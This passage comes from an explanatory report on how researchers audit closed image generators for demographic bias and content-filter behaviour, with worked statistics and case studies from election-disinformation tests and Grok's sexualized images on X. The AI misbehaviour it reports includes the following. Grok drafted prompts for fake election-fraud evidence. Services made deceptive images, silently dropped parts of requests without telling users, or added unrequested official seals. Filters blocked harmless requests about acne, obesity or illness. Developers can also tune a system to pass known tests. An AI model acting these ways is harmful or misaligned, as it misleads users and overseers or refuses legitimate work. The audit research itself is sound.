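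- **Places:** "A person from Baltimore"
- **Occupations:** "A person who works as a software developer"
- **Surnames:** "A person with the last name Charles"

None of these prompts mentions race, but each is statistically related to it. The researchers took the idea from US antidiscrimination law, where courts accept similar indirect evidence. For example, a lender that refuses mortgages in certain neighborhoods may be discriminating by race even if it never records it.

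They used 50 prompts of each kind and made 100 pictures per prompt with each of three models. Imagen 4 Fast was the only closed one. To compare each set of pictures with the census, they used total variation distance:

distance = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₖ − qₖ|)

Here p₁ is the first group's share of the pictures and q₁ is its share of the population. For example, an invented city might be 60% Black, 30% white and 10% Asian. If a generator draws its people as 20% Black, 70% white and 10% Asian, the distance is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4 + 0) = 0.4, so 40% of the pictures would have to show someone from a different group to match the city.

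| Model | Average distance from US data |
|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 0.310 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.312 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.452 |

Even a perfect generator would show a distance of about 0.06 for a typical mix of racial groups, because 100 random pictures rarely match a population exactly. All three averages are far above that.

Imagen 4 Fast drew too few Black people. Gemini labeled only 172 of Imagen's 15,000 pictures, or about 1.1%, as showing a Black person. For every prompt where the census share of Black people was above 5%, the model's share was lower. The largest gaps were for places and surnames with a high proportion of Black people. All three models did well with surnames that point clearly to a national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim.

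The ranking depends on which country is used for comparison. Stable Diffusion was the furthest from US data, but Mucher and colleagues note that its pictures were closer to the world's population, which has a much larger share of Asian people. It also produced the widest range of skin tones.

Mucher and colleagues leave the choice of target to schools and other institutions. They don't recommend the census, since matching it can reproduce past exclusion. For example, only about 5% of US lawyers are Black.

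Employment statistics are the usual baseline for occupations. Contreras compared the pictures with both employment statistics and equal shares. On average, the 13 models showed men in 93.0% of the pictures for male-dominated jobs, while men held 81.1% of those jobs in US data, so the models exaggerated the real imbalance.

In female-dominated jobs, the generators drew men 22.5% of the time, while men hold 17.0% of those jobs. By these figures the generators slightly understated the imbalance, though Contreras describes this as exaggeration too. The difference was not statistically significant. Compared with an equal split between men and women, both sets of pictures were heavily skewed.

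Contreras asked four language models to find the employment statistics and used the median of their answers. The answers were fairly consistent, but all four models could have repeated the same mistake.

Opposite stereotypes can cancel out in an average. Men made up 46.7% of the people Runway's Gen-4 depicted overall, but 96% for male-dominated jobs and only 4% for female-dominated ones, the widest gap among the 13 models tested.

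### Testing the difference

A statistical test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the observed one. Balestri used a chi-square test to compare GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini. If gender didn't depend on the model, each would have drawn about 616 men in 1,600 pictures, but GPT Image 1.5 drew 1,130 and Gemini drew 101. The test statistic was 1,395, far above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the usual 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

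A statistically significant difference can still be unimportant. The racial mix differed significantly between Gemini and GPT, although both drew almost only white people. The difference came mainly from the few others, who were Latino or Middle Eastern in Gemini's images and mostly Black in GPT's.

A statistically insignificant difference does not prove that a generator is balanced. In Weinmann's audit, 48% of DALL·E 3's 64 pictures for "person" showed women, which was not significantly different from half. But with so few pictures, the underlying rate could be anywhere from 36% to 61%.

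Of the 13 models he tested, Contreras singles out Amazon's Nova Canvas as the only one with no significant difference between male-dominated jobs, where it drew 64% men, and female-dominated jobs, where it drew 37.5%. With about 25 pictures in each group, that 26.5-point difference has a margin of error of about 27 points, so Nova Canvas might have no bias of this kind or a gap of more than 50 points. It looked the least stereotyped of the 13, but a larger test would be needed to show how balanced it was. Contreras also works for Aymara, which sells the testing tool he used, although this doesn't mean the results are wrong.

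A permutation test needs fewer assumptions about the data. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, used one to study objects rather than people. They made 2,700 pictures with GPT Image 1, Imagen 4 and Stable Diffusion XL, using prompts such as "car" and "car for women". For each comparison they had 20 pictures from the plain prompt and 20 from the prompt that named a group:

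1. They measured how much the two sets differed in features such as color and shape.
2. They mixed all 40 pictures together and split them at random into two new sets of 20.
3. They measured the difference between the new sets, and repeated the shuffle 1,000 times.
4. If fewer than 1% of the random splits gave a difference as large as the real one, they called the result significant.

GPT Image 1 consistently drew black cars for men and pink ones for women. Its backpacks for young adults did not differ significantly from its ordinary backpacks. The study made 120 such comparisons, so about one would be significant at the 1% level by chance even if the models had no stereotypes.

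Small samples can be enough when an effect is very large. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, tested whether users can reduce bias by asking for diversity. They compared neutral prompts for five occupations, such as "A CEO in an office", with versions that added an explicit request for diversity. They used five models and aimed for ten pictures per condition. These are some of the results:

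| Model and occupation | Women, neutral prompt | Women, diversity prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, CEO | 70% | 100% |
| DALL·E 3, teacher | 70% | 60% |
| Imagen 4, software engineer | 0% | 90% |
| Imagen 4, nurse | 100% | 40% |
| Grok-2 Image, CEO | 0% | 100% |

The researchers didn't run significance tests. For Grok-2 Image, a change from no women in ten pictures to ten in ten would happen by chance about once in 92,000 tries, so the prompt clearly had an effect. The change in DALL·E 3's pictures of teachers could easily be due to chance. Some other published percentages, such as 29%, are impossible with ten pictures, so some conditions must have had fewer.

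Asking for diversity often replaced one skew with another. The CEOs in Imagen 4's pictures went from all white to 89% Asian and 11% Black, counting only people labeled Asian, Black or white. A user who wants a balanced set of pictures may do better to specify each person separately.

Researchers can also mislead themselves by trying many prompts and measures and reporting the most striking ones. Weinmann and colleagues guarded against this by preregistering their study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collected the data. Readers can therefore see that their prediction about "person" was wrong. They also collected pictures twice, about four weeks apart in March and April 2025, so that a brief change in one service would be less likely to decide the result.

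### Comparing audits with company figures

Balestri's 70.6% men can't be set directly against the 79% that OpenAI reported for 4o image generation. The two tests differ at nearly every step:

| | OpenAI | Balestri |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 4o image generation | GPT Image 1.5 |
| Date | Published March 2025 | January 2026 |
| Route | Apparently ChatGPT | API on Microsoft's Azure cloud |
| Prompts for one person | Included "a doctor" and "a happy person" | Four phrases for an unspecified person |
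| Pictures per prompt | 20 | 400 |
| Labels | OpenAI's classifier | DeepFace |

The lower figure therefore isn't evidence that OpenAI reduced its gender bias. For the same reasons, the rise in the share of white people from OpenAI's 67% to Balestri's 96.9% doesn't show that racial bias got worse. The choice of prompts alone could account for either change, since GPT Image 1.5's share of men varied by 72 points among Balestri's four phrases. Using a chat app instead of an API can also affect the results, because the app may rewrite a prompt that the API passes on unchanged.

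Independent audits differ from one another in the same ways:

| Audit | Closed products tested | Pictures per prompt and product | Who or what labeled them | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kayser-Bril | DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6 | Not stated | Nobody | None |
| Raza and colleagues | DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and others | Up to 10 | People | The neutral prompt |
| Contreras | 13, including GPT Image 1 and Nova Canvas | 1 | Language model | Equal shares; labor data |
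| Choi and colleagues | GPT Image 1, Imagen 4 | 20 | Language model | The neutral prompt |
| Weinmann and colleagues | DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 | 64 | People | Equal shares |
| Balestri | GPT Image 1.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 400 | DeepFace | Equal shares; the other model |
| Mucher and colleagues | Imagen 4 Fast | 100 | Language model | US demographic data |

A shared tool would make results easier to compare. The University of Virginia's *Audit Image Generators for Racial and Skin Tone Bias* lets anyone repeat Mucher's audit for a fee. A full run makes 15,000 pictures and takes hours. The tool works only with models on Replicate, a service that hosts models for developers, so it can't test a generator that is available only in its maker's own app.

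### Linking a measurement to a harm

Counting who appears doesn't show how a generator portrays them. Weinmann and colleagues made another 768 pictures with prompts for "man" and "woman". Women's faces filled less of the picture, 10% on average compared with 13% for men. Women also tilted their heads more, by 7.7 degrees compared with 5.6, and had broader smiles in the two generators that drew smiling people. Earlier research links these features to lower status.

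Mucher and colleagues looked at whether people in the same group resemble one another too closely. In all three models, darker-skinned faces were more alike than lighter-skinned ones. The gap was largest in Imagen 4 Fast, but that result is based on only 40 dark-skinned faces.

Auditors therefore need to decide which harm they are looking for before they choose a measure. Luna, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, a paper accepted at FAccT, a research conference on fairness and accountability, propose a standard form for this. Each form, called a THUMB card, describes where people will use the generator, how gender bias might appear there, which harms it could cause and which measurements would detect them. The cards distinguish five kinds of harm:

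| Harm | Example | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Neutral prompts rarely produce women | Share of women |
| Stereotyping | Nurses are women and engineers are men | Link between gender and occupation |
| Dignitary | Women appear in sexualized poses | Rate of sexualized pictures for each gender |
| Quality of service | "A woman doctor" produces a nurse | How often the picture matches the prompt |
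| Effect on opportunities | Pictures change who seems suited to a job | Viewers' bias with and without seeing the pictures |

The same skew can matter more in some settings than in others. If a generator draws men by default, a teacher making a classroom poster can ask for a woman. If police use it to sketch a suspect from a vague description, the same default could point an investigation towards men. Luna and colleagues recommend a light check for the poster, starting with the share of each gender. For the police sketch, they recommend several kinds of measurement, repeated with different wordings, and a record of the software's known errors.

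On such a card, Balestri's figures would be evidence of representational harm. A separate test is needed to show whether either model follows a request for "a woman doctor" as reliably as one for "a man doctor". The cards cover only gender and are still a proposal, which Luna and colleagues have not yet tried with working auditors.

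## How outsiders test content filters

Some researchers send fixed requests to image generators to see what they will produce. When the Brennan Center for Justice asked six generators for fake election pictures in spring 2026, all six produced some. By October, ChatGPT had become clearly safer, while Gemini and Meta AI made convincing fakes more readily than before. Other researchers sample pictures that users have already published to measure how much harmful material people have made with a service. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used this method in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) to estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

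### Sending the same requests to every service

A test with fixed requests has four steps:

1. Write a set of requests, usually on a subject that the companies' rules restrict.
2. Send each request to every service.
3. Code each response as refused, altered or produced. An altered picture leaves out or changes part of what the request described.
4. Repeat the test later with the same requests to see whether the filters have changed.

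The Brennan Center based its requests on false claims that recur in US elections, such as rigged voting machines and fraudulent mail ballots. Lawrence Norden, a vice president at the center, described the design in an interview, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). His team asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for fake evidence of election fraud. Most of the chatbots declined, but Grok wrote the prompts. Every tool the team then tested produced "at least a decent number" of deceptive images or other media, a description too vague to rank the tools by failure rate.

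The team sent its image prompts again in October. This table combines the accounts of Ahmed and EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026):

| Service | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasional realistic fakes | Cartoons or refusals |
| Gemini | Fakes with a visible watermark | More realistic fakes with only an invisible watermark |
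| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |
| The other three | Some fakes | Little change |

Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, found that safety improved on one company's service, worsened on two others and stayed about the same on three. These results are weak evidence for the general decline that the title suggests.

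The Meta AI example is weak evidence because it relies on a single prompt, and chance affects the response. If a service refused a prompt half the time, tests in April and October would give a refusal followed by a picture one time in four, even if nothing had changed. The ChatGPT result is more convincing because it held across the election fraud prompts.

ChatGPT's filters also depended on its speed setting. In the first round, a slower version that reasons before it answers would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a label marking it as fictional, while the fast version left the label off. By October, the fast version drew a cartoon of the memo and the slow one refused. A tester who had tried only the slow version in spring would have thought ChatGPT safer than it was for many users. Companies often reserve slower versions for paying customers, so an audit through a paid account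 can miss what most people get.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims, got a very different result for OpenAI at about the same time. Its *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator produced false images about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. Both findings could be right, because the Brennan Center asked mainly about voting and fraud while NewsGuard asked about candidates, and OpenAI may have tightened its filters for only one of these subjects. The testers may also have used different versions of the model or disagreed about whether a cartoon counts as a failure.

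In an earlier test, NewsGuard prompted Google's Nano Banana Pro with 30 false claims that had spread in October and November 2025. The model made a picture for all 30 on the first attempt. With only 30 prompts, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 10% at the 95% confidence level.

### Silent substitution

Some services practice silent substitution, in which they fulfill only part of a request without telling the user, as when Runway left the ballots out of its mail-tampering scene. Ahmed reports that models often did this in the Brennan Center's tests, making most of what the testers had asked for but dropping the incriminating detail.

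Substitution makes responses hard to code. Counting Runway's picture as a refusal gives the filter full credit even though the user now has most of a fake, while counting it as produced overlooks that the picture no longer makes the false claim. A separate "altered" category avoids both problems, but someone has to compare every picture with its prompt because the service returns no error message that a program could count. Ahmed also notes that a user can easily undo the substitution.

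Norden told Hendrix that tools also often added government seals or real officials that the testers had not requested, which made the fakes more convincing. A form that records only "refused" or "produced" would miss these additions too.

The choice of code can completely change a result. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, sent 7,200 requests for pictures of named politicians to DALL·E 3 through OpenAI's API. OpenAI blocked 1,227 of them, or 17%, and a simple count would treat the other 83% as produced. But OpenAI also rewrote the prompts, turning "Tim Walz", for example, into an unnamed male politician. Only 1% of the rewritten prompts still contained a politician's name:

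requests not blocked: 7,200 − 1,227 = 5,973

requests that reached the image model with a name: 5,973 × 1% ≈ 60

By this second count, fewer than 1% of the requests got through with the name intact, and in most of those the name was only "Vance", used as a first name. The pictures could still have resembled the politicians, which neither count measures.

Greene and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each rewritten prompt was to the original, on a scale where 1 means the same. The weekly average never fell below 0.92, even though the rewriting removed the one detail that made the picture politically sensitive. The podium, the crowd and the mood all remained, so automatic comparison of the prompts would not have revealed the omission.

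### Filters that change from week to week

Most audits test a service once, but Greene and colleagues sent the same 400 prompts to three services every week for 18 weeks, from August to November 2024. They based the prompts on 200 headlines about eight US politicians, taken from high-quality and low-quality news sites. Many described ordinary events such as a campaign rally, so blocking a prompt was not necessarily the right result.

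| Service | Requests blocked, out of 7,200 | Share | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, DALL·E 3 | 1,227 | 17.0% | Generally 15% to 20% each week |
| Stability AI, Stable Image Core | 1,063 | 14.8% | Almost none until late October, then about 64% |
| StarryAI, RealVisXL | 0 | 0% | No blocking |

OpenAI and Stability AI have similar average block rates but behaved very differently. Stability AI suddenly began blocking most of the prompts about two weeks before the election and continued until two weeks after it. During that period, it blocked 96% of prompts about people on the presidential tickets and 31.5% of those about other politicians. Greene and colleagues found no clear change in its published policy. An auditor's conclusion about Stability AI would therefore have depended on the test date, ranging from almost no filtering of politicians in September to strict filtering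 on election day.

OpenAI's overall block rate was steady, but the prompts it blocked changed from week to week. It blocked only one of the 400 prompts in all 18 weeks, and Stability AI blocked only two. Small differences in wording also mattered. Each headline had two prompts with the same meaning, and when OpenAI blocked one, it blocked the other only 25% of the time, not far above the 17% expected if the two decisions were unrelated.

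Greene and colleagues report that Stability AI made the same decision on both versions in 96% of cases. This figure includes all the pairs in which the service accepted both prompts, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's 25%. On the same measure, OpenAI would score roughly 75% to 80%. OpenAI was still less consistent than Stability AI, but the gap is much smaller than the one between the published figures.

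### Public figures

A much smaller test compared more services. In October 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked six image and video generators to show fifteen well-known people at a protest. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) gives the results:

- Grok accepted all fifteen.
- Meta AI declined only Taylor Swift.
- ChatGPT, which then used 4o image generation, accepted about half.
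- Gemini had been one of the most restrictive services, but after an update that month it made realistic pictures of several figures, including Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Swift.
- Sora, OpenAI's video app, produced people only if they had opted in.

These numbers show how permissive the filters are, not how often they fail, since a picture of a politician at a protest could be satire or a smear. ChatGPT declined about half of these requests, which is odd because OpenAI's rules for 4o allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they had opted out. Some of the politicians may have opted out, the protest may have triggered a different rule, or the filter may have made mistakes. The responses alone don't show which of these happened.

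Some accepted requests resulted in images that didn't look like the person requested, including Grok's and Meta AI's images of Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York. Coding these images as "produced" shows that the filter allowed the request, although a fake that nobody recognizes does little harm.

Plain requests like these are also a poor test of how well filters stop determined users. The detection company Reality Defender made deepfakes with Sora within a day of its release, although Sora was the strictest service in the Tow Center's test.

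### The 2024 election test

For an earlier report, *Fake Image Factories*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online abuse and disinformation, sent 40 prompts about the 2024 US presidential election to each of Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator. The tools produced election disinformation in 41% of the 160 runs. Midjourney did so in 65% of its runs, and the other three together did so in about a third of theirs.

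An image counted against a service only if at least two researchers agreed that it looked realistic and had no obvious errors, according to WHDH's *Top AI photo generators produce misleading election related images, study finds*. Image models have improved a great deal since then, so a service with the same filters could score worse today just because its images look more realistic. The 41% also combines ordinary requests with some runs in which the researchers tried to get around restrictions.

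With 40 runs, Midjourney's 65% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. It probably did perform worse than the others, but the sample is too small to tell by how much. The test's main value is now historical because all four services have changed since. Three of them already had policies against election disinformation when they failed the test.

### Harmless requests that filters block

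To measure over-blocking, testers have to send requests that the service should accept. In *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) used prompts about subjects that often carry social stigma, such as illness, poverty, disability and breastfeeding. They sent 161 prompts to Midjourney, three Stability AI models and DALL·E 3 in Microsoft's Image Creator. Of the 805 attempts, 24% were blocked in some way.

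For four of the five prompts about physical appearance, at least one service blocked the request. The services most often blocked "a person with severe acne" and "an obese person". A company might fear its model would draw such people in a demeaning way, but blocking these prompts means users see only people with clear skin and slim bodies. The filter would then make the service more biased, even if the image model could draw everyone equally well.

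Riccio and colleagues deliberately chose sensitive subjects, so the 24% is not a general rate of over-blocking. They included some subjects that the companies' rules forbid, when they thought the ban had more to do with stigma than safety. One category, which included artistic nudity, accounted for 43 of the 161 prompts. If the services had blocked all 43 and nothing else, the overall rate would have been 27%.

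The audit also shows how many forms a block can take:

1. The service rejects the prompt.
2. It makes the pictures but withholds them.
3. It shows a black screen.
4. It asks for a more specific prompt.
5. It returns fewer than the usual four pictures.
6. It blurs or pixelates the pictures.

The last four occurred only in Microsoft's service, which also blocked the most prompts. A tester has to decide whether getting three pictures instead of four counts as a block. If it does, Microsoft looks stricter than a service that makes one picture at a time and so cannot block part of a set.

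In 2024, Midjourney's guidelines explicitly prohibited non-explicit nudity and Microsoft's did not, yet Midjourney blocked the fewest prompts and Microsoft the most. Riccio and colleagues argue that "safety" partly reflects the values of the American companies that define it. Their evidence supports the narrower point that users can't predict from the published rules what a service will block, but it doesn't show why the companies block what they do.

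### Are filters stricter with images of women?

There are good reasons to suspect that filters treat women and men differently. OpenAI's filter for the DALL·E 2 training data removed a larger share of the material about women, and early versions of DALL·E 3 turned harmless prompts into suggestive pictures of women more often than of men. But an overall blocking rate, such as the 24% that Riccio and colleagues reported, isn't enough to confirm this, because the prompts may differ in many ways besides who appears in them.

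A better test would use pairs of harmless prompts that are identical except for one word, such as "a woman stretching on a beach" and "a man stretching on a beach". Here are invented results for 500 pairs:

| | Man's version accepted | Man's version blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's version accepted | 430 | 15 |
| Woman's version blocked | 45 | 10 |

The service blocks 11% of the requests for women and 5% of those for men. A McNemar test, which OpenAI also used to compare its models, takes only the 60 pairs with different outcomes:

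(45 − 15)² / (45 + 15) = 15

This is well above the 3.84 threshold, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

The test would show that the service treats the requests differently, but not which part is responsible. The filter may wrongly flag ordinary pictures of women, or the image model may sexualize women when the prompt doesn't call for it, and the filter may correctly block the results. The first problem calls for a better filter and the second for a better image model, but they would look the same to an outsider, who can't see the withheld picture. Repeating each prompt could help a little, because a check on the text alone would tend to block it every time, while a check on the picture would depend on what the model drew.

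It is unclear whether any current closed service has this bias.

### Counting what users published

In late December 2025, Elon Musk announced a feature that let people on the social network X edit posted pictures with Grok in one click. The feature became very popular on 29 December, and many people used it to make sexualized pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated how many of these pictures appeared on X from that day to 8 January 2026.

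Grok's image feature produced about 4.6 million pictures in those 11 days. The researchers took a random sample of 20,000 and used an AI tool to find photorealistic, sexualized pictures of people. For children, they used an AI-assisted process and then reviewed the pictures by hand to confirm that the person was clearly under 18. They scaled up the counts in proportion:

estimated total = (count in sample / 20,000) × all pictures

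All sexualized pictures: 12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

Sexualized pictures of children: 101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

The first result works out at about 190 pictures a minute. Because the sample was random, the usual formula gives the margin of error from sampling:

| | All sexualized pictures | Pictures that appeared to show children |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sample | 65% | 0.5% |
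| Estimated total | 3,002,712 | 23,338 |
| 95% margin of error | About 31,000 | About 4,500 |
| Range | 2.97 to 3.03 million | 19,000 to 28,000 |

The estimate for children is much less precise in relative terms because it comes from only 101 pictures. Even the bottom of the range is about 1,700 a day.

Labeling errors matter more than sampling for the larger figure. The AI tool had an F1 score of 95%, which combines precision and recall:

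F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If precision and recall were equal, wrong flags and missed pictures would cancel out, and the total of 3 million would be about right. But a tool with perfect recall and about 90% precision would also score 95%, and the true total would then be 2.7 million. With perfect precision and about 90% recall, it would be 3.3 million. The true total is therefore probably within 10% or so of 3 million, if the 95% score holds for this sample.

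The definition affects the count more than either kind of error does. "Sexualized" covered sexual poses and situations and visible sexual fluids, but also anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, so an ordinary beach picture would count. The researchers didn't examine the prompts or original photographs, so they couldn't tell whether the person had consented, whether the original was already sexualized, or whether a real photograph was involved. It would therefore be wrong to describe all 3 million pictures as nonconsensual deepfakes, although some victims were certainly real, including the deputy prime minister of Sweden.

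The count for children could be too high or too low. It includes pictures of children in swimwear, some of which may have been innocent. It leaves out anyone who wasn't clearly under 18 and any child the AI tool failed to find. The researchers also took steps to avoid viewing child sexual abuse material, which may have kept some of the worst pictures out of the count.

### What users ask for and what gets through

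The 65% for Grok is a share of the pictures that Grok made and posted on X. It leaves out every request that Grok refused, so it is not a filter failure rate. Some of the pictures may also have been within Grok's rules. According to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026), Musk wrote on 14 January that with its adult setting on, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real people.

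A simple formula connects the two kinds of test:

harmful pictures made = harmful requests × share that gets through

A test with fixed requests estimates how often a filter lets through the tester's own harmful prompts. A sample of published pictures estimates how many harmful pictures a service produces, or at least how many people posted. Suppose one service lets through 1% of harmful requests and receives 10 million, while another lets through half but receives only 10,000. The stricter service produces 100,000 harmful pictures and the other produces 5,000.

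One-click editing put Grok next to other people's photographs and made the results easy to share. This probably raised the number of requests enormously, which helps explain why the case became so large so quickly. A test with 100 fixed prompts before and after the feature's launch might have found the same failure rate both times.

| | Fixed requests | Published pictures |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How often a service complies | How many harmful pictures people made and posted |
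| What it misses | How often real users ask | Refused requests and pictures that stayed private |
| Possible before a launch | Yes, with early access | No |
| Comparing services | Straightforward with the same prompts | Needs a way to trace each picture to its generator |

It is hard to trace false election claims to a particular company's image generator. EconoTimes reports that NewsGuard had counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms on 12 platforms by 26 October 2026. The count doesn't establish which claims used AI, let alone which company's. The Grok pictures were easier to study because they came from one tool built into one social network.

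The 2024 election study tried to combine the two approaches. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) did 160 test runs and also found that people were already using Midjourney to make election disinformation. It found that fact-checks of AI images in Community Notes, X's system for user corrections, were rising by 130% a month. The increase could reflect more fakes, more alert users or both.

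Companies have the best data on real requests but publish little of it. Greene and colleagues note that OpenAI reported rejecting more than 250,000 requests for pictures of people on the two main US presidential tickets in the month before the 2024 election. The figure shows that demand was high, but measuring how well the filter worked would also require the number of requests that succeeded.

### Grok after January 2026

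X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026, and on 14 January it added technical restrictions on edits that undress people. Both changes came after the period covered by the 3 million estimate, so it can't show whether they worked. A second sample, taken the same way in February, would have been a good test.

The later evidence is less systematic. In June, a WIRED investigation found that Grok was still hosting sexualized deepfakes of prominent women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). xAI removed the pictures WIRED found. This shows that xAI's moderation still had gaps, but not how large they were. A picture online in June could also date from before the January restrictions, in which case xAI failed to remove old material but its new filter may not have failed.

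On 23 November 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon filed separate lawsuits over Grok's pictures. Both are suing SpaceX, X Corp. and two companies that used to operate under the xAI name. According to Popular AI, both rely on consumer protection law and argue that the companies misled people about their safeguards against nonconsensual sexual images, including child sexual abuse material. The courts have not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

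| | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Main allegations | The companies misrepresented their safeguards and how well they enforced them, and intentionally concealed risks | The companies gave misleading assurances and failed to disclose known defects; offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself unlawful |
| Remedies sought | Court order, restitution for consumers, return of gains, civil penalties | Permanent court order, return of gains, penalties to be specified at trial |
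| Maximum penalty per willful violation | $2,500 | $25,000 |

X's safety team replied that X and Grok prohibit sexual content involving minors and explicit pictures of real people made without their consent. The team said users had deliberately got around the safeguards and that the company had since tightened its protections and was working with law enforcement.

That defense would be more persuasive if the harmful pictures had required unusual effort. The January estimate doesn't show whether they did, because the researchers didn't look at the prompts. Tests with plain requests from the same period and the company's records of what users typed could help. Virginia alleges that people could still produce abusive pictures after X restricted the feature to paying users. It also says its investigators got inconsistent results when they tested Grok shortly before the suit. These filters are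 often inconsistent, as OpenAI's treatment of the headline prompts showed, so a few refusals would not prove that Grok's safeguards were working.

The number of pictures may matter less to the penalties than it seems, because Oregon wants the court to count each misleading statement, omission or unfair tactic as a separate violation. A single assurance could have preceded thousands of pictures. The courts will also have to establish what the companies told consumers and how Grok behaved at the time. A new test can't show how Grok behaved in January, because its filters have changed since then, but the pictures people posted that month are still evidence.

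## What outside tests cannot establish, and what further access would add

An outside test can show what an image service did with a particular request. It usually can't show which part of the service was responsible, and the result may not hold for another date, app, country, account or language. Companies could remove much of this uncertainty, without handing over a model, by showing researchers the rewritten prompts, keeping fixed versions available and disclosing which filter blocked a request. Testers also risk losing their accounts and, if they test for child abuse images, breaking the law. In April 2026, the UK passed a law that lets ministers authorize such tests, but it is unclear whether they have authorized anyone.

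### A balanced result does not show what balanced it

Two services could both show women in 50% of their pictures of "a doctor". Service A's image model draws women half the time. Service B's image model draws women only 10% of the time on its own, but a chat model adds "woman" or "man" to each request at random.

Users of the two apps see the same mix, but Service B's balance is easier to lose. If its owner licenses the image model to another company without the rewriting step, that company's customers will see 90% men in their images. A change to the chat model's instructions could have the same effect.

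Making more pictures with the same prompt won't distinguish the two services. After 10,000 pictures from each, an auditor would know both shares to within about one percentage point, but not how either service reached 50%. More accurate labels wouldn't help. Nor would asking for "a woman doctor", because both services would comply. These tests have a better chance:

| Test | Service A | Service B | When it fails |
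|---|---|---|---|
| Read the rewritten prompt | No gender added | "Woman" or "man" added | The service hides the text |
| Use a route without rewriting | 50% women | 10% women | Every route rewrites prompts, or the other route uses a different model |
| Request sets of four pictures | All four the same gender in 12.5% of sets | All four the same gender in every set | Service B rewrites the prompt separately for each picture |
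| Use wording that the rewriting may not recognize | Probably near 50% women | Nearer 10% women | The rewriting recognizes it, or Service A's model is less balanced on unusual wording |

The third test works because Service A's model in effect chooses a gender afresh for each picture:

chance of four alike = 2 × 0.5⁴ = 12.5%

If Service B writes one prompt for the whole set, all four doctors will match. Service A would produce five matching sets in a row only about once in 33,000 tries. A mixed set would be less informative, because it could come from Service A or from a version of Service B that rewrites the prompt for each picture.

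Reading the rewritten prompt is the most direct test, but it isn't always possible. In 2024, Kayser-Bril could see DALL·E 3's rewritten prompts through the API but not in the ordinary interface. One seven-word prompt about a German politician at dinner became a long description that gave him four companions, two women and two men, each from a different ethnic group. Someone who saw only the picture might have attributed that variety to the image model rather than to the rewritten prompt.

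An output filter can also produce a misleading balance. Suppose the model draws women in a share m of its pictures, and the filter releases a share w of the pictures of women and a share v of the pictures of men:

observed share of women = m × w / (m × w + (1 − m) × v)

Suppose 60% of the pictures a model generates show women and the rest show men, and the filter passes 60% of the pictures of women and 90% of the pictures of men. Users would then receive equal numbers of each, so an audit would find no imbalance, although the model favors women and the filter wrongly blocks many pictures of them. An auditor should notice that 28% of the requests failed, unless the service retries without telling the user. DALL·E 3 made a second attempt when its classifier flagged a picture.

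Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a general weakness of tests that use only inputs and outputs is that an auditor can't study the filters separately from the rest of the system. A system can also pass a simple discrimination test while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the test can correct the results on it without fixing the cause of the bias.

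### A missing picture does not show which filter acted

When a service returns no picture, the chat model may have declined, a filter may have blocked the text or the finished picture, the account may have reached a limit, or the server may have failed. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists the difficulty of telling these causes apart as one of the main obstacles to testing closed systems.

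In Kayser-Bril's audit of 8,700 pictures, about 40 other requests produced no picture, and almost all of them were in German. The services gave no reason. A filter may have misread German words, or there may have been a technical fault, and the failures alone don't show which.

The same audit found that Midjourney returned no picture for any prompt containing "Trump", although many people have that name. A blocklist would explain why a single word decided the outcome, but so would a classifier that had learned to react strongly to the name.

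Error messages can help narrow the reasons a request failed. Riccio and colleagues used them to distinguish some rejected prompts from cases in which a service made pictures and then withheld them. A black screen gives much less information, and even a specific message is only as reliable as the company's description of its own system.

The time a refusal takes can also help show whether the service made a picture before refusing. Midjourney reported in 2025 that its V7 model took about 22 seconds per job in fast mode, according to Stanford CRFM. If a refusal arrives after one second, the service has almost certainly not made a picture. A refusal after 25 seconds is harder to interpret, because the request could have spent that time waiting in a queue.

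When a picture does arrive, a tester also cannot tell whether the output filter checked and approved it or was not running. To find out, the tester would need a picture that the filter should block, which means getting past all the earlier checks first.

### One result does not cover the whole service

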